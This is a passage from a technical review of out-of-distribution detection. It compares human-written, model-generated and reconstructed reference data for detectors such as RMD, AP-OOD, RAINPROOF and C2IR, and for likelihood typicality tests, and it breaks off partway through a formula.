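Hofmann and colleagues also tested RMD, using 10,000 C4 documents for the background. According to their algorithm, the model generates both the foreground and background references for the output score. Their AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.934, not far below the 0.958 that Ren and colleagues obtained with a human-written foreground. On Newsroom, Hofmann and colleagues obtained 0.974 and Ren and colleagues 0.962. Both papers reported at least 0.995 on Reddit stories and chat dialogues.

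The background's contribution therefore differed greatly between the two papers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it raised AUROC by 0.307 with the decoded foreground but by only 0.014 with the human-written one. One plausible reason is that the model's general style largely cancels out when both references are decoded. Stock failures should also be more common in the background than in the foreground, so an output containing one would look relatively abnormal even if the foreground contains a few.

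This is good evidence that human-written answers for the normal class add little when a developer can collect a broad background, at least in summarization. The number of background examples still matters, because the covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues therefore evaluated RMD only with 1,024 or more background examples.

The weakness on legal text reappears in the later paper, where moving from output MD to output RMD reduced the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.304 on legal sentences and from 0.782 to 0.662 on medical text. A human-written foreground therefore did not cause the weakness.

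### Unusual tokens disappear in an average

Without a background, replacing the plain average of the token vectors can recover much of the loss.

Hofmann and colleagues use two-token texts to illustrate the weakness of averaging. Each normal text has one token near $(1,1)$ and the other near $(-1,-1)$, while each OOD text has one near $(-1,1)$ and the other near $(1,-1)$. All these texts average to about $(0,0)$, so no distance between averages can separate normal texts from OOD ones, however good the reference data are.

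Their method, AP-OOD, starts by writing MD as a sum over $D$ directions $v_j$, where $D$ is the dimension of the embedding:

$$\mathrm{MD}(w;\mu,\Sigma) = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(v_j^T w - v_j^T\mu\right)^2$$

It then replaces the plain average $w$ with a separate weighted average for each direction. If the text has token vectors $g_1,\dots,g_T$, the weight of token $i$ for direction $j$ is

$$p_{ji} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v_j^T g_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(\beta\, v_j^T g_k)}$$

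The reference mean also becomes a weighted average over the tokens of all the ID texts. With $\beta=0$, every token in a text gets the same weight. As $\beta$ rises, the tokens that point most strongly along $v_j$ dominate the average.

In the two-token example, with direction $v=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the tokens of a normal text project to 2 and −2. The first gets a weight of 0.982, so the weighted average is about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text project to 0, so its weighted average is 0. The squared distance from the reference is about 3.7 for the OOD text and 0 for the normal one.

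AP-OOD learns the directions by minimizing the average distance of ID texts, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. Training needs no OOD examples.

On decoded outputs, this reduced FPR95 on all four summarization test sets. The values below are percentages.

| OOD test set | Output MD | Output AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 89.5 | 29.6 |
| Newsroom | 49.1 | 28.2 |
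| Reddit | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| SAMSum | 15.3 | 4.1 |
| Mean | 41.5 | 16.3 |

With decoded outputs, the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.627 for MD to 0.935 for AP-OOD, nearly the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues reported for plain MD with human summaries. On the other three test sets, AP-OOD with decoded outputs slightly exceeded their scores. Decoded outputs evidently contain enough information to detect unfamiliar news, and MD scored low because of how it summarised that information.

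Hofmann and colleagues did use some outliers to tune AP-OOD, choosing $\beta$ and the other settings by how well each version separated ID texts from a validation set of C4 documents. A developer without such documents might choose worse settings. The mean FPR95 for outputs was 33.7% at a $\beta$ of 0.25 and 16.6% at 0.5, although Hofmann and colleagues describe the results as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2.

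One of their ablations gives the strongest reason to doubt that the reference explains the whole gap between the two papers' results. With $\beta=0$, the method uses plain averages, as Output MD does, but it learns its directions instead of computing them from the covariance. Its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.777, compared with 0.627 for Output MD. Changing only how the distance is estimated therefore moved the result by 0.15, about half the gap between the human-written and decoded references.

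It is also unclear what AP-OOD detects in real summaries. Hofmann and colleagues examined the tokens that received the most weight and found it hard to trace a text's unusualness to one token or a small group. The two-token example shows what averaging can hide, but anomalies in real summaries may be spread across many tokens.

The improvement was smaller in translation, where mean FPR95 for outputs fell from 84.3% to 70.4%. On legal text, AUROC was 0.574, lower than the 0.642 with MD.

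A developer may also be able to avoid choosing reference answers by testing the input instead. In summarization, AP-OOD had a mean FPR95 of 4.7% when applied to the encoder's vectors for the input, far better than its 16.3% on outputs. It can also reject an article before the model writes anything. In the paper's timing test, encoding a batch of 32 texts took 28 milliseconds, while encoding them and generating outputs of a fixed length took about 35 seconds. At that rate, generating 100,000 reference summaries would take about 30 hours on one GPU, although one-sentence summaries would be quicker.

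Output scores can still be worth computing when the aim is to judge the answer itself. In Ren and colleagues' summarization tests, output RMD tracked human quality ratings better than input RMD did.

### Next-token probabilities as the reference

Darrin and colleagues designed RAINPROOF for cases where a developer can use a model only through an interface that returns probabilities, so embeddings are unavailable. Its reference also comes from the model's own outputs, but it consists of next-token predictions rather than embeddings.

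1. *Build the reference set.* The model answers a set of ID inputs. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and RAINPROOF averages these distributions over the answer. Each ID input contributes one averaged distribution.
2. *Represent the new case.* The model answers the new input, and RAINPROOF averages its next-token distributions in the same way.
3. *Find the closest match.* The OOD score is the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any member of the reference set.

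With $\mathcal{R}$ for the reference set and $\bar p(x)$ for the averaged distribution of the new case, the score is

$$a(x) = \min_{p\in\mathcal{R}} D_\alpha\big(p\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big), \qquad D_\alpha(p\|q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

The divergence $D_\alpha$ is zero when the distributions are identical. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more influence to improbable tokens, and values near zero worked best in the dialogue experiments.

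Darrin and colleagues compared this with a version that has no reference set. It averages how far each next-token distribution is from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, so the score is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens.

A reference set can reveal differences that the distance from uniform misses. Suppose that, with a vocabulary of three words, the averaged distributions for normal inputs are either $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ or $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$, and a new input gives $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. All three are equally far from uniform, but with $\alpha=0.5$ the new distribution has a divergence of 0.81 from both members of the reference set. Using the minimum divergence also allows normal answers to form several groups, which a single Gaussian does not.

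The tests covered specialised translation models, a chatbot fine-tuned on customer-service dialogues, and BLOOMZ, a large multilingual model that follows instructions. German served as the OOD language for BLOOMZ because its developers had not specifically trained the underlying model on German. The table gives AUROC, with RAINPROOF's scores based on $D_\alpha$.

| OOD inputs | No reference set | Generated reference set | Mahalanobis baseline |
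|---|---|---|---|
| Another language, specialised translators | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Another domain, specialised translators | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Unexpected conversations, chatbot | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| German, BLOOMZ | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The generated reference set clearly helped for the chatbot and for BLOOMZ, made almost no difference for new domains, and hurt for new languages. Part of that drop may come from averaging. The version with a reference set averages the model's word distributions across steps before measuring them. If the model is certain that the first word is A and the second is B, the average gives each a probability of 0.5, which makes the model look uncertain. The version without a reference set measures each step before averaging, so it preserves the certainty at each step. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having a reference set.

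The reference set can be fairly small, since using more than about 1,200 examples made little difference in the dialogue experiments. Scoring takes about 0.09 seconds per case, compared with 0.002 without a reference set, because the method has to search for the closest match.

Unusual predictions don't necessarily mean bad answers. In the domain-shift experiments, the translators did nearly as well on OOD texts as on normal ones. Their average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, was 43.3 on OOD texts and 46.9 on normal ones. At a threshold meant to accept at least 80% of normal texts, the detector using the generated reference removed 63% of the OOD texts, but the average BLEU of the remaining OOD texts fell to 37.4 because it had mostly removed good translations. The version without a reference set raised that average to 46.2. A developer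 who cares about translation quality could therefore get worse results by choosing the detector with the higher AUROC.

RAINPROOF provides evidence that a generated foreground can work, but not that it works better or worse than a human-written one. One could build the human-written version by feeding reference translations to the model and recording its next-token distributions. For the specialised translators, this would need no new data because their developers also released the training sets.

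### A controlled experiment

A proper comparison would use one model, one set of inputs and one sample size, and change only whether the reference answers are human-written or generated. Translation suits this best, because WMT15 and ParaCrawl both come with human translations. The foreground and background could each use human-written or decoded translations, giving four versions of RMD. All four would be tested on decoded outputs, with the same layer, averaging and decoding method.

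The toy model makes predictions for all four versions, in the same two cases as before.

| Foreground | Background | AUROC, style unchanged | AUROC, outputs visibly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Human-written | Decoded | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Decoded | Human-written | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Decoded | Decoded | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In this toy model, decoding both references is at least as good as any alternative. A decoded foreground with a human-written background is the combination to avoid, because the detector then treats machine-like style as a sign that an output is normal. These predictions are somewhat biased towards the decoded pair, because the toy background has exactly the same average as the OOD outputs, and a real web crawl would match them less closely.

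The experiment should also include plain MD with each foreground, since the largest gap between the papers appeared without a background. This part could use the summariser and XSum, where every article already has a human summary. A gap of about 0.3 on CNN and Daily Mail articles would show that the reference caused the earlier result. If the two foregrounds scored about the same, something else must have caused it, such as the checkpoint or how the papers computed their embeddings.

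If the human-written reference did perform better, there would be two possible reasons. Failed outputs may lie even further from human writing than ordinary machine summaries do, or the decoded summaries of BBC articles may include enough failures to make similar outputs on CNN articles look normal. Removing the obvious failures from the decoded reference and refitting it would help show which explanation is right. If AUROC then rose to the level of the human-written reference, the failures were the problem, but if it barely changed, the distance from human writing would be the better explanation.

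Also scoring held-out human summaries of BBC articles would measure that distance directly. Another experiment could use a different model's summaries as the reference, feeding them through the decoder like the human ones. If they worked as well as human summaries, the reference could be machine-written, as long as it lacked the patterns specific to this model's outputs.

A small experiment would be enough. In the summarization tests of Hofmann and colleagues, the AUROC of output MD had a standard deviation of at most 0.0035 across five data splits, so even a difference of 0.03 should be easy to detect.

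## Rebuilding a reference from a classifier without its training data

A summarisation model can generate its own reference outputs, but an image classifier only outputs class scores. If its developers have deleted or withheld the training images, anyone who wants a reference has to extract it from the classifier's weights.

### What the weights still hold

The last layer of a classifier holds one weight vector per class and multiplies an image's feature vector by each to get the class scores. Training pulls each class's features towards its weight vector, so the class weights can stand in for class averages. Wang and colleagues' detector relies on this when it compares an image's features with the main directions of the class weights. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 512 features but only 10 classes, so the class weights span at most 10 dimensions. Scoring takes about 0.012 milliseconds per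 image, compared with 8.26 for a nearest-neighbour search through the training data.

Many classifiers also contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep activations in a stable range. Each layer of the network has many channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training it keeps a running average of each channel's mean, and another of its variance, updating them after every batch of images:

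$$m \leftarrow \lambda m + (1-\lambda)\,m_{\text{batch}}$$

The finished network needs these averages to process new images, so they remain available when the training data are gone.

*Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (Begon and Geurts, 2021) uses the stored values without generating any images. One of its scores standardises each channel with its stored mean and variance, averages the result over the image, squares it, and averages over all channels. Another measures how far the spread within each channel is from its expected value of 1. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class, is a baseline that needs no reference.

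| OOD test set | Stored means | Stored standard deviations | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.893 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.803 | 0.965 | 0.919 |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 0.342 | 0.550 | 0.871 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.227 | 0.474 | 0.901 |

The stored statistics detect noise almost perfectly, but they are close to chance or worse on ordinary photographs. Reversing the score would help on LSUN, but it would also make random noise look normal. Without data, a developer can't know which kind of input to expect.

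The results below chance may occur because batch normalisation averages over all classes together. Suppose one channel averages −2 for boats and 2 for birds, with a variance of 1 in each class and equally many images of both. The layer then stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. An OOD image with a value of 0 matches the stored mean exactly, although hardly any boat or bird does. If OOD images average 0, also with a variance of 1, the distance from the stored mean has an AUROC of only 0.14, compared with 0.73 for the distance from the mean of the predicted class. A detector therefore needs class-specific statistics, which batch normalisation doesn't store.

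### Turning noise into images

Model inversion is a way to recover them. It runs a classifier backwards, searching for an image that produces a chosen output. Researchers first used the idea for artistic effects and later to create training images for copying one network into another. Chen and colleagues use it in Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing (C2IR), the method from the first section that turns random noise into synthetic images of each class. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and every change to the pixels of an image $\hat x$ is meant to reduce a loss:

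$$\mathcal{L}(\hat x) = \mathrm{CE}(f(\hat x), c) + \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - m_l \rVert + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - v_l \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the chosen class, such as birds. The cross-entropy term CE is small when the classifier confidently predicts that class. The other two terms are small when the means $\mu_l$ and variances $\sigma_l^2$ of the activations in each layer match the stored values $m_l$ and $v_l$.

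These terms partly conflict. The first pushes the image toward a bird, while the others push activations toward values typical of all ten classes together. In the boat-and-bird example, the synthetic birds' mean could fall anywhere between the stored mean of 0 and the true bird mean of 2. If it were 1, and the synthetic boats' mean were −1, the AUROC would be 0.26. The synthetic statistics would be closer to the truth than the stored ones but still useless for detection.

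Chen and colleagues checked this for one class, birds. Layer by layer, they compared the stored averages with the average activations for 1,000 real birds, 1,000 SVHN images and their synthetic birds. The synthetic birds' averages were closer to the real birds' averages than the stored ones were. This is encouraging, but the example shows why being closer isn't enough by itself.

Better inversion may reduce the error. *NaturalInversion* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) combines features from several layers of the classifier and trains a small generator for each batch of images. The paper reports that the resulting images match the original data better than those from earlier inversион methods. However, it tests their usefulness for compressing and copying networks, and neither task involves recognising unfamiliar images.

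Inversion of this kind also needs batch-normalisation layers, which vision transformers lack. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for training medical-image models on a sequence of datasets, instead runs the trained model over all its training data once more and saves the mean and variance of its features. This works only while the data are still available. A developer who has them could also save each class's feature mean and covariance, which would provide a ground-truth reference without generating any data.

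### From synthetic images to a score

C2IR compares a new image only with the synthetic images of its predicted class $c$. It first averages each channel's activation over the picture, which gives $\bar A_{l,k}(x)$ for channel $k$ of layer $l$. It then combines the channels into one number per layer:

$$a_l^c(x) = \sum_k \beta_{l,k}^c\,\bar A_{l,k}(x)$$

The OOD score is a weighted sum of the distances from the synthetic averages, where $D_c$ is the set of synthetic images for class $c$:

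$$S(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^c \left| a_l^c(x) - \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{\hat x \in D_c} a_l^c(\hat x) \right|$$

Both sets of weights also come from the synthetic images. A channel gets a high weight $\beta$ if increasing its activation would raise the score for class $c$. A layer gets a high weight $\alpha$ if the class score was sensitive to $a_l^c$ as the image developed from noise. Chen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by taking the gradient at each step of the inversion, dividing it by the change in the class score since the previous step, and averaging over all steps. The divisor is the same for every layer, so it doesn't affect how the layers compare at a given step. But it gives the most influence to steps where the class score barely changed, which seems an odd choice.

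Reducing a layer to one number discards a lot of information. If two channels have equal weights, for example, an image with activations of 3 and 1 gets the same value as one with 2 and 2. But the synthetic images then need to supply only one average per layer and class, without reproducing the variances and correlations of real images, as a Mahalanobis distance would require.

### Testing the claim of parity with full access

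Chen and colleagues describe C2IR as comparable to a detector with full access to data. That detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, with real ID images for the reference and real OOD images for tuning. The table gives the AUROC of both on a ResNet-34 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, along with the AUROC of softmax confidence from another table in the paper.

| Method | Data used by the detector | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
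|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Real ID and OOD images | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| C2IR | Synthetic images | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Softmax confidence | None | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Gram matrices | Synthetic images | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.942 |

The claim is fair on these three test sets, where C2IR is never more than 0.008 behind, but none of them closely resembles CIFAR-10. The most similar set in the paper is CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of small photographs but different classes. C2IR's AUROC there was 0.911, and at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 41% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 5% of SVHN images. Chen and colleagues give no full-access result for CIFAR-100, so the claim is untested where detection is hardest.

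A full-access Mahalanobis detector might not have done well on CIFAR-100 either. Wang and colleagues also used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and in their experiments the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.958 on SVHN but only 0.569 on CIFAR-100. A nearest-neighbour method with access to the real training images reached 0.929 on CIFAR-100. How hard it is to match full-access detection therefore depends on which full-access method is used for comparison.

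The last row of the table shows that a detector designed for real training data can do poorly with synthetic images. The detector comes from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019). A Gram matrix records how strongly pairs of channels are active together. The detector stores the range of each entry over the training images and flags new images with values outside those ranges. Sastry and Oore report that it generally equals or beats the best earlier detectors on OOD images that are far from the training data. When the ranges came from synthetic images instead, it did worse than softmax confidence on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and no better on SVHN.

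Chen and colleagues blame the shift between synthetic and real images, and ranges are particularly vulnerable to it. If an entry runs from 2 to 7 in real birds but from 4 to 6 in synthetic ones, a real bird with a value of 3 looks anomalous. Two other methods, which have to be trained on ID images, did even worse when given only synthetic ones, with average AUROCs of 0.654 and 0.461 over the three test sets. C2IR therefore seems to succeed because it requires very little of the synthetic images.

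A direct test would run C2IR twice, once with class averages from synthetic images and once with averages from the real training images. The paper's tables don't include the run with real images, so they can't show how much accuracy C2IR loses by using synthetic ones.

### What generating images adds

An ablation in the same paper comes closest to isolating the benefit of generation. Chen and colleagues replaced the synthetic class averages in their score with the stored batch-normalisation averages, and tested this with four ways of weighting the layers: their own weights, random weights, equal weights, and the second-to-last layer alone. The synthetic averages gave better detection in all four cases. This fits the boat-and-bird example, where a separate mean for each class was missing.

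But a detector can also use the class weights without generating images. Begon and Geurts found that scores based on the last layer and the predicted probabilities worked better on photographs than the stored statistics did. One such score measures the angle between an image's features and the weight vector of its predicted class. Begon and Geurts therefore add up most of their scores, after rescaling each one by its mean and standard deviation on random noise. The noise puts the scores on a common scale and doesn't represent normal images.

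This combined score is hard to compare with C2IR because the classifiers and the versions of the test images differ. All three papers report softmax confidence, so it gives a rough common baseline. One minus AUROC is the chance of ranking an ID-OOD pair wrongly. The table shows how much of that error each method removed relative to softmax confidence on the same classifier.

| OOD test set | C2IR (synthetic images) | Wang and colleagues (class weights) | Begon and Geurts (combined score) |
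|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79% | 76% | 73% |
| LSUN | 74–81% | not reported | 15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65–74% | not reported | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 25% | not reported |

For house numbers, generating images seems to add almost nothing, since all three methods remove about three-quarters of the errors. On CIFAR-100, C2IR removes a slightly larger share of the errors than the class-weight method but has a lower AUROC, 0.911 against 0.936. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier for 1,000 epochs with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, and this probably helped every detector they tested.

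The large differences on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet favour generation, but they could also reflect how the images were prepared, because resizing can leave traces that a detector picks up. Chen and colleagues used two versions of each test set, one resized and one cropped, and the ranges in the table cover both. C2IR did well on both versions, so resizing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

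Generating synthetic images takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, C2IR needs 25,000 of them, each produced by a separate optimisation. At the same number per class, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 2.5 million. Chen and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and leave efficiency to future work. The class-weight method needs a single matrix decomposition, and its average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.89, higher than that of detectors that used the real training data. It is probably the better method to try first for a developer who has only a classifier.

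### Generators trained on the real images

Training a separate generator on the real ID images can make synthetic ones much more realistic. In *SIO*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023) did this to improve the classifier itself. For CIFAR-10, they produced a million synthetic images with the generator StyleGAN2 and trained the classifier on batches of 80% real and 20% synthetic images. They then applied 18 existing OOD detection methods to classifiers trained with and without the synthetic images.

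| ID data | OOD data | Real images only | Real and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.863 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four dissimilar datasets | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.772 |
| CIFAR-100 | Four dissimilar datasets | 0.803 | 0.837 |

These AUROCs are averages over the 18 methods. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, detection improved in 35 of 36 comparisons. Both conditions used the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more varied images make the classifier rely less on superficial cues, which OOD images can easily share. In support of this, they find that detection generally improves as the number of synthetic images grows.

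None of this is evidence that synthetic images can replace real ones. The generator learned from the real images, so the method doesn't help someone who has lost them. The synthetic images also change which features the classifier learns, whereas a reference only describes where normal images lie in the existing feature space.

If anything, the experiments on the mixing ratio suggest the opposite. Detection was best with 80% or 90% real images, and any real share from 20% to 90% gave better detection than training on real images alone. Pooling CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images with the million synthetic ones makes the real share about 5%, and detection was then worse than with real images alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the synthetic and real distributions. A reference made entirely of synthetic images would be fully subject to those differences.

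Detection also depends on the quality of the generator. Among six generators of the same general type, AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.917, and those whose images were statistically closer to the real ones mostly gave better detection. Measuring that closeness requires real images. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tested only categories for which a generator could produce plausible images. They excluded the tench, for example, because people often hold up this fish in the training photographs, and the generator learned irrelevant details as a result.

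### References from class names

Text-to-image models can generate ID images from class names alone. *LAPT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model, or retrieves matching photographs from the web, to improve a detector based on CLIP. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a detector can compare a picture directly with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Changing the wording of the phrase can move FPR95 by more than 10 percentage points. LAPT learns better wording from the collected images. With ImageNet as the ID data and similar images as OOD, the learned wording gave an AUROC 5.7 percentage points higher than the best handwritten phrases.

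LAPT still uses the embedded text as its reference, and the generated images only help tune it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) groups LAPT with methods that use a few ID images, even though LAPT's users need to supply only class names.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes RONIN, which uses a generated image more directly. RONIN uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to redraw part of a picture with in-distribution content, and then scores the picture using CLIP similarities. Because it makes a new reference for each case, it doesn't need to estimate the statistics of a whole class.

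Text-to-image samples used as a fixed reference may not match the real distribution. *Forte* (2024) used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to modify real photographs, and varied how closely the output had to follow them. The less closely the generated images had to follow the photographs, the further they moved from the real distribution. Images generated from class names have no source photograph to follow. *Forte* also reports that statistical tests often miss subtle differences between real and generated images, so a reference can pass such a test and still be wrong.

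Even a few real images make simpler methods possible. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes class averages at several layers from a small labelled set. These averages are close to what C2IR tries to recover by inversion. The images may not need labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley and Culbertson (2026) fit a single Mahalanobis reference to unlabelled features from large pretrained models. Across 59 combinations of model and task, they find that such features can support accurate detection and that the choice of detector matters less as the models grow.

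A small labelled set could also supply the comparison missing from the C2IR experiments. Someone could compute one set of class averages from real images and another from inverted images, then score CIFAR-100 images against each, keeping the layers and weights the same.

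## Judging a likelihood against the model's own samples

Some generative models assign a likelihood to every possible input, and a low likelihood can be used as a sign that an input is OOD. But a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles often gives house numbers a higher likelihood than it gives such photographs. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, tested this score with Glow, an image model that turns random noise into pictures through reversible steps and so gives an exact likelihood. They trained Glow on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and tested it against the house numbers in SVHN. The AUROC was 0.063, which means that in about 94% of pairs of one house number and one photograph, the house number got the higher likelihood.

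A raw likelihood is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect for a normal input. We can get that value from the model itself by drawing samples and computing their likelihoods.

### Why the most probable image can be abnormal

A Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), each with variance 1, has its highest density at the mean, which could be a plain grey image. But every dimension of a sample deviates a little from the mean, and together these deviations put a typical sample at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. The log-density is 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the mean than at an average sample, yet practically no sample looks like the mean.

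Almost all of a distribution's samples fall in its typical set, the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy. The entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of those samples. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that image models behave like the Gaussian. They cite a model of clothing images that gave an all-black picture the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had seen the model generate one. A model trained on CIFAR-10 also never produced anything that looked like a house number.

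Their typicality test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs and a model $p$ with entropy $H(p)$, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H(p)\right|$$

The threshold is the value of $\hat\epsilon$ that 99% of batches of held-out real images stay below.

Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, so larger batches are easier to judge. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, while flagging 1% of ordinary batches. The test fails when OOD inputs have the same average likelihood as normal ones. When PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, was trained on clothing images, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters. The clothing and letter images had almost identical likelihoods, and the test uses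 no other information.

### The entropy gap

The test needs $H(p)$, which has no simple formula for a neural network. How well the model fits determines whether an average over its own samples is the right value to compare real inputs with.

The average negative log-likelihood of real data is the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the data distribution:

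$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[-\log p(x)] = H(\text{data}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,p)$$

Subtracting the model's entropy gives the difference between real inputs and model samples, the entropy gap:

$$\text{gap} = H(\text{data}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,p) - H(p)$$

The gap is zero for a perfect model. The KL divergence is never negative, so a model with less entropy than the data has a positive gap, and real inputs look less likely to it than its own samples. A model with more entropy than the data can have a negative gap.

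Suppose the data have 100 independent dimensions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is right about everything except that its standard deviation is 1.1. The gap is then

$$\frac{100}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1.1^2} - 1\right) \approx -8.7 \text{ nats}$$

This model is excellent by the usual measure of quality, KL divergence, which is only 0.85 nats, compared with a data entropy of about 142 nats. The rest of the gap comes from the model's entropy, which is 9.5 nats too high.

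The negative log-likelihood of a single model sample has a standard deviation of 7.1 nats, so one ordinary input will usually pass a test based on such samples. For the average of 25 inputs, the standard error is 1.4 nats. The average for a batch of 25 ordinary inputs therefore lies about 6 standard errors from the model's entropy, and a detector that took both its reference and its threshold from model samples would flag the batch.

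More dimensions make this worse, because the gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 3,072 dimensions and the same 10% error, a single ordinary input would lie almost 7 standard deviations below the model's average. Pixels in real images aren't independent, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them, but small errors can add up in the same way.

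A gap of zero doesn't show that the model is right. Suppose real values are always close to −1 or 1, and someone fits a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real values and model samples then have the same average negative log-likelihood, but the model produces many values near 0, which never occur in the data.

### Samples compared with training data

Nalisnick and colleagues preferred training images to model samples based on a comparison that used the same model and test sets for both. It is one of the few controlled comparisons between a generated and a ground-truth reference. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged using Glow's likelihoods.

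| Training data | OOD data | Batch size | Entropy from training data | Entropy from model samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Letters (NotMNIST) | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Letters (NotMNIST) | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 16% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

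The effect of using samples ranged from almost no loss in detection to complete failure. The false alarm rate stayed at 6% or less in both versions, presumably because both used real images to set the threshold.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the worse results mostly to the samples' likelihoods being more spread out. The entropy gap could explain a score of 0%. Suppose real batches average between 997 and 1,003 nats, and the model's entropy is 1,010. Real batches then lie 7 to 13 nats from the reference, so the threshold has to be about 13 to accept them. The test then accepts any batch between 997 and 1,023, including an OOD batch at 1,015. A reference of 1,000 with a threshold of 3 would have rejected that batch.

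On the other side of the real data, the test becomes slightly more sensitive, because all the permitted false alarms now fall there. This fits the one setting where samples worked better than training data, which used batches of two MNIST digits. The digits have higher likelihoods than the clothing images, so they would lie on the sensitive side if the model's entropy was above the real average. This is only an inference from the pattern of results, but plotting the three averages for each model would test it.

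### Is the model at fault or the test?

Typicality can explain high OOD likelihoods without assuming the model is wrong, because even a perfect model can give its highest density to inputs that never occur. Other researchers think the models are wrong. Bergamin and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that misestimation is the main reason OOD data get higher likelihoods, and that both the architecture and the maximum-likelihood objective can cause it. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes a similar argument using a one-dimensional Gaussian fitted to data with several separate peaks. As in the example with values near −1 and 1, the fitted model has its highest density at 0, where there are no data.

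A model's samples are as good a reference as real data if the model is right and only the use of its likelihood is naive, but they contain the model's errors if it is wrong. If the models were perfect, the two entropy estimates in the last table would differ only by sampling noise, so the results on letters are evidence of misestimation, at least for that model. Nalisnick and colleagues expect the sample-based version to improve as models get closer to the true distribution.

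But a better test likelihood may not be enough. Bergamin and colleagues trained Glow on clothing images with two different optimisers. The two resulting models had nearly the same likelihood on test data (3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension, where lower is better), but the typicality test's AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.481 for one and 0.699 for the other.

### A distance between gradients

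Bergamin and colleagues combine typicality with Rao's score test, a classical statistical test that uses more information than the likelihood itself. For each input, they compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, written $g(x)$. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the input's likelihood fastest, and how fast. The score is

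$$S(x) = g(x)^T I^{-1} g(x), \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[g(x')\,g(x')^T\right]$$

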